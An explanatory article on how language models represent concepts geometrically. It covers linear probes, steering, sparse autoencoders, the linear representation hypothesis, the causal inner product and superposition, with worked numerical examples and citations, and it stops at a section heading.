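# The geometry of concepts in language models and what sparse autoencoders assume about it

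## What does it mean to say that a language model represents a concept?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model computes long lists of numbers on the way from the text to the probabilities. A concept here is any property of the input or output that can vary, such as language, tense or day of the week. The geometry of concepts is the study of how the lists vary with the text. For example, French and English sentences might produce lists in different regions, and the seven days of the week might lie along a line or around a ring. Much of the research on how models work internally assumes that each concept has its own direction in the space of these lists. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train on the lists to get an inventory of such directions.

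### From text to vectors and back

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from the current and earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on that position alone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a running sum. After any layer, the residual stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out.

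An activation vector is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token or text. A list of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and d = 4,096.

To get back to words, the model compares the last activation vector $h_L$ with one stored vector per token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

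$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)),$$

where the rows of $W_U$ are the unembedding vectors and LN is a normalisation that brings activation vectors to a standard scale. The comparison is a dot product: multiply matching coordinates and add up. Each token gets one such score, its logit, and the softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total.

An example with two dimensions, three tokens and no normalisation shows this. The last activation vector is (2, 1), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for the French "le" and (−1, 0) for "7". The logits are 2, 1 and −2, which give probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%.

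The dot product also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine, called the cosine similarity, compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and 0.8 for (2, 1) and (1, 2). A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. It can be a line or a plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. Attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, often work in subspaces of 64 or 128 dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

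If we rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the matrices around it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. We therefore have no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 1,207, to stand for anything, which is why we look for directions instead. There is more reason to expect it of the neurons inside a feed-forward block, since a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they often don't stand for a single concept either. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

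### Reading a concept and changing one

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict whether, or how strongly, a concept is present. Researchers collect activation vectors from labeled texts and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it isn't. For example, if the concept is "the text is French", with $w$ = (−1, 1) and $b$ = 0, the activation vector (2, 1) has a score of −2 + 1 = −1, so the probe classifies the text as English. The points with a score of zero form a line (in more dimensions, a flat surface called a hyperplane), and the probe can be accurate only if such a boundary separates the French examples from the English ones.

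Steering means changing an activation vector during a run in order to change the output, usually by adding a multiple of some direction and letting the rest of the computation proceed. Adding (−1, 1) to (2, 1) gives (1, 2). The logits become 1, 2 and −1, so "le" now has a probability of about 71%, against 26% for "the". The probe's score moves from −1 to +1. We can calculate these effects by hand because the change comes at the end of the model. An earlier change would pass through many nonlinear layers, and the only way to learn its effect is to run them.

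In the example, one vector did both jobs, but a vector can do one without the other. Suppose the activation vectors had a third coordinate, equal to 1 for French text and 0 for English, and every unembedding vector had a zero there. A probe on the third coordinate would be perfect, yet changing that coordinate would not change any of the probabilities. An accurate probe is therefore evidence that the information is available, but we need a further test to show that the model uses it. This gap is one reason researchers mean several different things by a "linear" representation.

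### Word vectors

The idea of concept directions is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that simple arithmetic worked on word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. For example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for queen. The natural explanation was that the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen". That vector would then be a direction for gender.

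Later work weakened the claim without overturning it. In *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar distinguish two explanations that the standard analogy test conflates. Offsets from countries to capitals might be similar merely because country vectors lie in one region and capital vectors in another, in which case wrong pairs such as France–London would show the same offset. Or a regular transformation might hold specifically for the correct pairs. They conclude that the standard test is flawed, but that several popular embeddings still encode linguistic regularities. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) drops the requirement of parallel offsets and assumes only that a hyperplane can separate the two classes of words, as a linear probe does.

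The other ancestor concerns words with several senses. "Tie" can be a garment, a drawn match or a physical act, but it has only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

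Under their model of how text is generated, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that sense. To test this, they created artificial ambiguous words by taking pairs of unrelated words and replacing both words in each pair with one made-up token throughout Wikipedia. They then learned a vector for each token and compared it with the predicted sum. With GloVe embeddings, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for ten pairs and still 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

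Knowing that the vector is a sum doesn't identify its parts, because infinitely many weighted sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues addressed this by requiring all words to share one set of parts. They searched for about 2,000 vectors, which they called atoms of discourse, such that a sum of at most five came close to each word's 300-dimensional vector. The five atoms for "tie" were near "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "goalless" and "equaliser"; "wires" and "cables"; and "soprano" and "baritone". The researchers acknowledge that the last is a mistake and that the procedure often gets the final atom or two wrong. Allowing more atoms per word finds more senses, but also adds atoms that match no sense.

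### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

The general name for this kind of search is dictionary learning. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) state the problem in *Projecting Assumptions* as

$$\min_{D,\; z \ge 0}\ \sum_x \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, which are the same for all the data. The entries of $z$ are the amounts of each atom in a particular $x$, so they differ from input to input. The first term is the reconstruction error. $R(z)$ is a penalty that favours lists with few nonzero entries, usually the sum of the entries, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a sparser list.

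There are usually more atoms than dimensions, which makes finding the best $z$ hard. Even with the atoms known, the exact version of the problem is NP-hard, as Bricken and colleagues note, so no efficient general method is known. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single cheap formula, the encoder, and learns it together with the atoms:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

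$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \quad \text{(averaged over the data)}$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector $b_d$ from the activation vector, multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant to each result. The nonlinearity, ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives one number per atom, called a latent, which is active when it isn't zero. The decoder adds up the atoms, which are the columns of $W_d$, each multiplied by its latent. The atoms must have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making atoms longer and latents smaller. The number of active latents is the sparsity, or L0. The penalty uses the sum of the latents instead, because a count changes only in whole-number jumps and so gives training no useful gradient.

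Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler form in which the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix, so the same vector detects a concept and rebuilds its part of the activation. Later designs mostly change the nonlinearity or the penalty.

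This example applies the whole procedure to the activation vector (3, 4), using a dictionary of three two-dimensional atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each row below gives a combination of atoms that equals (3, 4) exactly.

| Latents | Active latents | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 |
| (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 3 | 0.6 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 0.5 |

Reconstruction error can't choose among the three rows. The penalty does, and it picks the third.

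The encoder still has to arrive at (0, 0, 5) in one step. Taking the dot product of (3, 4) with each atom gives 3, 4 and 5. All three latents are active and their sum rebuilds (6, 8), twice the right answer, because the atoms overlap and the dot products count the same content more than once. An encoder whose weights differ from the atoms can do better. Let its rows be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (2, 1.5), with constants 0, 0 and −7. For (3, 4) it computes −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU leaves (0, 0, 5). It also correctly gives (3, 0, 0) for (3, 0) and (0, 4, 0) for (0, 4). But for (6, 8) the third latent comes out as 17 instead of 10, because one matrix multiplication and a cut-off at zero can only approximate the search. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar adjustment in their trained networks, where the encoder vectors for closely related atoms tilt apart, which reduces the overlap.

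People can often interpret the atoms found on real activations. Cunningham and colleagues found one whose latent is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token. They also used atoms for a kind of steering. In sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", they replaced the values of selected latents with values from a run with a different name in Bob's place, and added the corresponding multiples of the atoms to the residual stream. Bringing the output close to that of the other sentence took fewer edits with atoms than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation.

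### Atoms from any data

All of this can happen even if the activation vectors were not sums of a few atoms. Suppose the data has a single concept that varies continuously, so that the activation vectors spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with the four atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose encoder takes the dot product with each, rebuilds every point of the circle exactly with at most two active latents. If all four atoms are turned by 10 degrees, or by any other angle, the reconstruction is still exact and the average penalty is the same, because the points are spread evenly. The loss therefore gives no reason to choose one of these dictionaries over another. A researcher who looked only at the output would see four directions, no error and high sparsity, and could easily conclude that there were four concepts instead of one.

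Hindupur and colleagues go further and conclude from their analysis that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all", because each design can pick out only concepts whose arrangement suits its encoder. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of the features SAEs find or whether those features are a convenient description after the fact. They take no side, but they suspect the features reflect something real because they found similar ones in different models.

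They also ran a check showing that the atoms alone are little evidence of what a network has learned. They trained an SAE on a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Another language model then wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active. By this automatic score, the median latent from the random network was easier to explain than the median latent from the trained one. Many of the random network's latents were active on just one particular token, a pattern that comes from the text and requires no learning. The trained network did better when the language model used each explanation to judge which tokens the latent would make more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, the rate of guessing, for the random one.

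## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Researchers usually state the hypothesis as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace this wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The survey counts 165 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2024, and 612 by December 2025. The usual wording doesn't specify what a direction has to do to represent a concept, and people use the term for at least four different claims.

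### Displacements, readouts, sums and subspaces

The oldest claim is that changing one concept and nothing else moves the activation vector by about the same displacement $v$ every time, so that $h_b - h_a \approx v$ for all matching pairs. Word-vector arithmetic depends on this, and so do many steering methods, which average the activation vectors of texts with a concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and add the difference to other activation vectors.

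Other researchers mean that a linear probe can read the concept off the activation vector, as $w \cdot h + b$. This is a different claim, because a probe can work even when adding the concept moves activations in inconsistent directions. Suppose a concept is absent at (0, 0) and (0, 5) and present at the matching points (1, 3) and (1, 2). A probe that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 makes no mistakes, but the displacements are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their cosine is −0.8. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where classes can be separable without any consistent direction for turning one into another. Displacements can also be consistent when no linear probe works. If a concept is absent at 0 and 5 on a single axis and present at 1 and 6, every displacement is +1, but no threshold separates the two groups.

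Sparse autoencoders need a claim about the whole activation vector:

$$h = b + \sum_i x_i W_i,$$

where each $W_i$ is the direction of one concept and only a few of the amounts $x_i$ are nonzero on any input. We could find a hundred excellent probes without learning whether the rest of the vector is a sum of this kind.

Finally, a concept might occupy a flat subspace of several dimensions, such as a plane, with no single direction that stands for it.

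Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many concepts they cover. Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with separating a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can reply that they didn't mean to include the concept in question.

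### Concepts defined by pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the displacement claim into a definition and proved how it relates to probing and steering. They work at the end of the model, where the softmax turns dot products into probabilities. They write $\lambda(x)$ for the final activation vector of a text $x$, which they call its embedding, and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding vector of a token $y$.

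Park and colleagues define a concept as something about the output that can change in isolation. They consider only concepts with two values and put those values in order, as in male⇒female. Pairs of words that differ only in the concept's value, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"), specify the concept. They are called counterfactual pairs and written $(Y(0), Y(1))$. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely, whatever the value of the other. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable, because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian aren't, because a word can't be switched to French and to Russian at once.

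A vector $\bar\gamma_W$ is the unembedding representation of a concept $W$ if every counterfactual pair satisfies

$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\, \bar\gamma_W \quad \text{with } \alpha > 0.$$

The factor $\alpha$ may differ from pair to pair, so the pairs have to share a direction but not a length. A readout then follows in one step:

$$\log \frac{P(Y(1) \mid x)}{P(Y(0) \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0))\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma_W.$$

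The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels in their ratio. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "the" had the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "le" had (0, 1). Their difference is (−1, 1), and its dot product with the activation vector (2, 1) is −1. "Le" should therefore be $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times as likely as "the", which agrees with the 27% and 72% in that example.

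So $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a probe without being trained as one, though it can differ from a trained probe. If French texts were more often about men, a probe trained to detect French could pick up some of the gender direction, while $\bar\gamma_W$ depends only on the word pairs.

For steering, Park and colleagues use pairs of texts instead of pairs of words. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," give different probabilities for the gender of the next word but, ideally, the same probabilities for everything causally separable from gender. If all such pairs differ by a positive multiple of one vector $\bar\lambda_W$, that vector is the embedding representation of $W$. They prove that it satisfies

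$$\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. Adding $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ to the activation vector therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to $c$, and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" alone.

The probing vector and the steering vector are generally different. Suppose the unembedding representations are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French. Steering with the probing vector for gender, (1, 0), raises both the gender score and the French score by 1. A vector that changes only gender must have a zero dot product with (1, 1), so it is a multiple of (1, −1). By the same argument, the steering vector for French is a multiple of (0, 1).

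### The causal inner product

Having one vector per concept instead of two would be convenient, but it requires a rule for converting one of the two vectors into the other. Choosing that rule amounts to choosing an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is only one option, since any symmetric matrix $M$ that gives every nonzero vector a positive length defines an inner product $\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top M b$.

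Training doesn't choose among them. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\beta$, and replace every unembedding vector $\gamma$ by $A\gamma + \beta$ and every embedding $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$ transposed. The new dot product is

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda) \cdot (A\gamma + \beta) = \lambda \cdot \gamma + \text{a number that is the same for every token}.$$

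The extra number cancels in the softmax, so every probability and the training loss stay the same, even though the angles between unembedding vectors can change a lot. Park and colleagues conclude there is no obvious reason to expect the ordinary cosine between two concept vectors to be meaningful.

Their proposal is to choose an inner product in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product, and they prove that multiplying by its matrix turns each concept's unembedding representation into its embedding representation. In the example, the matrix is

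$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends (1, 0) to (1, −1) and (1, 1) to (0, 1), the two steering vectors we found by hand. The proof requires enough separable concepts to span the space, which means 4,096 concepts for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

Nobody has such a list, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about the vocabulary. If we pick a token at random, knowing whether it is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it is male or female. More precisely, $\bar\lambda_W \cdot \gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z \cdot \gamma$ should be uncorrelated over the vocabulary when $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable. Let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the unembedding representations of a full set of separable concepts, scaled to length 1 in the causal inner product. Then the assumption gives

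$$M^{-1} = G G^\top \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = G D^{-1} G^\top,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and $D$ is diagonal with positive entries. The assumption doesn't determine $D$. Park and colleagues take it to be the identity, which amounts to supposing that all the concepts vary equally over the vocabulary. With that choice $G$ drops out, and

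$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1},$$

which anyone can compute from the model's unembedding vectors. Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which means rescaling the space until their cloud is equally wide in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents each as a vector with 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, each with between 4 and 63 word pairs. Most were grammatical, such as verb⇒past tense and noun⇒plural, but they also included country⇒capital, male⇒female and four pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the paired words' vectors, leaving out one pair, and measured how well that pair's difference lined up with the average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the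 held-out pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs like "bus" and "seats".

Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. The exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or different languages. Park and colleagues estimated the French⇒Spanish direction only from word pairs, but it also worked as a probe that separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The male⇒female direction didn't separate these passages.

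They tested steering by computing $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ for male⇒female and adding multiples of it to the embeddings of 15 prompts that LLaMA-2 would normally continue with "king". For "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" at a multiple of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. By 0.4, "king" was no longer in the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word at 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second. The log-odds of "King" over "king" barely changed, as the theorem predicts for a causally separable concept.

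The 15 prompts are weaker evidence than they may seem. At the last layer, adding $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $c\,\bar\lambda_W \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$, which doesn't depend on the prompt, so the shift has to be the same for all 15. The experiment can still show that the estimated vector has a large dot product with the gender difference and a small one with the capitalisation difference.

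Like the causal inner product, the ordinary dot product made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. They suggest that initialisation or some implicit effect of training may be responsible. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) later argued that training is responsible in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, using a simplified model of next-token prediction in which gradient descent leads to nearly perpendicular vectors for independent concepts. But the ordinary dot product gave frequent⇒infrequent a large overlap with many unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2, and it didn't capture meaning at all in a second model, Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still worked.

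Critics doubt that perpendicularity means much. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64, so almost any two unrelated vectors look perpendicular. Lee and colleagues report further work by Golechha and colleagues showing that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular without any causal separability. Golechha and colleagues conclude in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the perpendicularity reported for categories and hierarchies appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

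I think this objection is right about the near-zero values, and probably about the Gemma comparison, since whitening would produce that result for almost any vectors. But it doesn't explain the values that aren't near zero, which follow a pattern that random vectors wouldn't show. With the causal inner product, English⇒French overlaps strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish, which doesn't involve French. With the ordinary dot product, its overlap with all three is low.

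### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalise the problem with the inner product. They argue that anyone who makes a claim about representations should say which changes of coordinates change only the description. "Group action" is the mathematical term for a family of such changes and their effect on each object.

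Suppose we rewrite all activation vectors as $h' = Ah + t$, with $A$ invertible. The objects in the four claims then change in different ways:

| Claim | Object | In the new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | $v = h_b - h_a$ | $Av$ |
| Readout | $w \cdot h + b$ | weights $A^{-\top}w$, constant adjusted for $t$ |
| Sparse sum | directions $W_i$, amounts $x_i$ | directions $AW_i$, same amounts |
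| Flat subspace | a line, plane, etc. | its image under $A$, with the same dimension |

For example, let $A$ stretch the first axis by 2 and leave the second alone. The perpendicular displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is now 3 and each has length $\sqrt 5$, so the cosine of the angle between them is 3/5 = 0.6. A probe with weights (−1, 1) gives the activation vector (3, 4) a score of 1. The stretch moves that vector to (6, 4), and halving the probe's first weight, which makes the weights (−0.5, 1), keeps the score at −3 + 4 = 1. The same change to any probe preserves its score on every input. Parallel displacements also stay parallel. For example, (1, 1) and (3, 3) become (2, 1) and (6, 3).

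Any invertible change of coordinates preserves parallelism, readouts and the dimension of a subspace. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling preserve angles and cosines. Lengths, distances and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder change even under uniform scaling. None of the four claims mentions an angle or a length, yet much of the evidence for them consists of cosines. Yao and colleagues conclude that the geometry comes from the evidence rather than the hypothesis.

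The causal inner product handles a change of coordinates better than the ordinary dot product because it changes with them. If we stretch the unembedding vectors and recompute their covariance, the inverse covariance compensates exactly for the stretch, so perpendicular concepts stay perpendicular. The angles therefore don't depend on the coordinates, but the assumption behind them could still be wrong. Parallelism may be even more robust. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

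The amount of freedom also depends on where in the model we look. An attention head takes dot products between query and key vectors. If we multiply all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose, every dot product stays the same. The cosine between two keys can therefore differ between models that compute the same function. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it isn't a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

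Yao and colleagues also find studies that switch from one mathematical object to another partway through. In one, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They estimated a single vector, then both added it to activation vectors, where its length affected the result, and removed it by projection, where only its direction did. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues think they support two claims with different requirements, and that the conclusion that there is "a single refusal direction" combines them.

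Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of numbers, and that the angles in that model are facts about it. But they argue that these should be treated as facts about one training run until someone shows that they are stable across random seeds, and that researchers rarely check this.

### Linear concepts with several dimensions

Linearity doesn't require a concept to have only one dimension, though the short statement of the hypothesis suggests it does. Yao and colleagues cite Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, for this point. On Olah's reading, a representation is linear if the vectors of different concepts add when the concepts occur together and a more intense concept contributes a proportionally longer vector. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the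 one-dimensional version, in which the direction identifies the concept and the magnitude along it is the concept's intensity.

Colour could be a two-dimensional case. Suppose a hue $\theta$ with intensity $r$ contributes

$$r\,(\cos\theta \; u + \sin\theta \; v)$$

to the activation vector, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed perpendicular directions. Doubling the intensity doubles the contribution, and the contribution of some other concept, such as language, simply adds to it. Olah's conditions both hold. But red and green aren't multiples of one vector, so hue has a plane instead of a direction. The displacement claim fails as well, since a turn of 30 degrees adds a different vector depending on where it starts.

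People can agree about an experiment and disagree about what it means for the hypothesis. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which lies in a plane. Lee and colleagues list this among the counterexamples to the strong version, while Yao and colleagues regard it as compatible with linearity because an invertible linear map always takes planes to planes. They disagree about whether "linear" includes planes. Every set of activation vectors lies in some subspace, even if only the whole space, so the wider reading excludes very little unless it also requires the subspace to be small and the concept's contribution to add to the others.

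### Beyond single-token pairs

Park and colleagues' definitions need pairs of words that are each a single token. This excludes even some common words, such as "princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that some concepts have no such pairs. For example, the sentence "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token in it is untrue. Word pairs can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards.

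Nguyen and Leng therefore start from pairs of whole prompts, one with the concept and one without, and take the difference $d_i$ between their activation vectors at some layer. They choose a matrix $\Psi$ to set the geometry and scale each $\Psi d_i$ to length 1. They then assume that these unit vectors scatter around the true direction $\mu$ according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. Its density at a unit vector $l$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, \mu \cdot l)$, where $\kappa$ measures how tightly the vectors cluster. Multiplying the densities of all the observations gives $\exp(\kappa\, \mu \cdot \sum_i l_i)$, which is largest when $\mu$ points along the sum. Translated back into activation space, the estimate is

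$$\text{direction} \propto \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\lVert \Psi d_i \rVert}.$$

Suppose there are just two differences, (10, 0) and (0, 1), and $\Psi$ is the identity. The usual average points about 6 degrees from the first axis because the longer difference dominates. Nguyen and Leng's estimate counts each pair equally, so it points along (1, 1), at 45 degrees.

They try two versions of $\Psi$, the identity and the whitening from Park and colleagues, so which geometry to use is still an open question. They also define a concept simply as a unit vector, which gives up the requirement that it not affect other concepts. If the truthful prompts are also longer or more formal than the untruthful ones, the estimated direction for truthfulness will include length or formality.

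Park et al.'s follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the definitions to features that have no natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, extends them by combining directions with thresholds. A concept like "bird" is the region where the readouts for several attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs, all exceed their thresholds.

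### Making the hypothesis testable

Whether a concept appears to be represented linearly can depend on how it is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were 99% accurate at telling whether a stone belonged to the player about to move, but only 62–75% accurate at telling whether it was black or white. The choice of data also matters. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in BATS, a larger test that supplied most of Park and colleagues' word pairs.

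Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies a model $M$, a location $l$ in it, a concept $f$ and a distribution of texts $\mathcal{D}$. They distinguish whether a concept is linearly represented from whether the model uses that representation. The concept is linearly represented if some linear map $Wh + b$ predicts it with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$, a tolerance set in advance. The model uses the representation if a specified change to it produces the corresponding change in the output.

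Park and colleagues' theorems hold for the last layer, because they rely on the softmax that comes directly after it, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle of the model. In one study of six concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, both were most effective at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues regard why the middle layers work best as an open problem.

Their definition also treats one concept at a time. Confirming many cases would support probing and steering for those concepts, but it wouldn't establish that a few directions at a time add up to the whole activation vector, which is the claim sparse autoencoders depend on.

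## How can a model store more concepts than it has dimensions?

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A model with 4,096 dimensions could therefore store at most 4,096 concepts without interference between them, and texts involve far more people, places and topics than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that aren't all perpendicular. This causes some errors, but they stay small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few concepts are active at once.

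### Nearly perpendicular directions

Nearly perpendicular directions are easy to find, because random ones will do. Suppose we toss a coin for each coordinate of a vector and set it to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. Every such vector has length 1, and the cosine between two of them is the average of d random signs. This is why it is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, the 1/64 mentioned earlier for 4,096 dimensions. Much larger cosines are very rare. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the standard bound

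$$\Pr\big(|w_i \cdot w_j| > \mu\big) \le 2\,e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs among n vectors, so the chance that any pair has a cosine beyond $\pm\mu$ is at most $n^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. With d = 4,096, if we draw 10,000 random directions, there is at least an 87% chance that no two have a cosine beyond ±0.1. If we accept cosines up to ±0.2, the same calculation allows more than $10^{17}$ directions.

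Now suppose the activation vector is a sum of concept directions, $h = \sum_j x_j w_j$, and we read concept i by taking the dot product with its direction:

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the amount we want, and the rest is interference from the other active concepts. If 64 of them are active with strength 1, the interference is a sum of 64 terms, each about 1/64 in size and random in sign. The terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number and is about $\sqrt{64} \times 1/64 = 0.125$ in size. An absent concept therefore reads about 0 ± 0.125, and a present one reads about 1 ± 0.125. A threshold at 0.5 is four standard deviations from either, so it misclassifies a concept about 3 times in 100,000.

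The noise depends on how many concepts are active, not how many are stored. With 4,096 active concepts, the noise would be about 1, as large as the signal. The number of stored concepts does affect the total number of false detections. A model with 100,000 concepts would have about three per input, while one with ten million would have about 300, several times the number of concepts actually present in the input.

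Interference also makes a model's weights harder to study, because a neuron that responds to one concept also responds slightly to the concepts that overlap with it. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats these accidental connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a model behaves in general, rather than on one example at a time.

### The toy models

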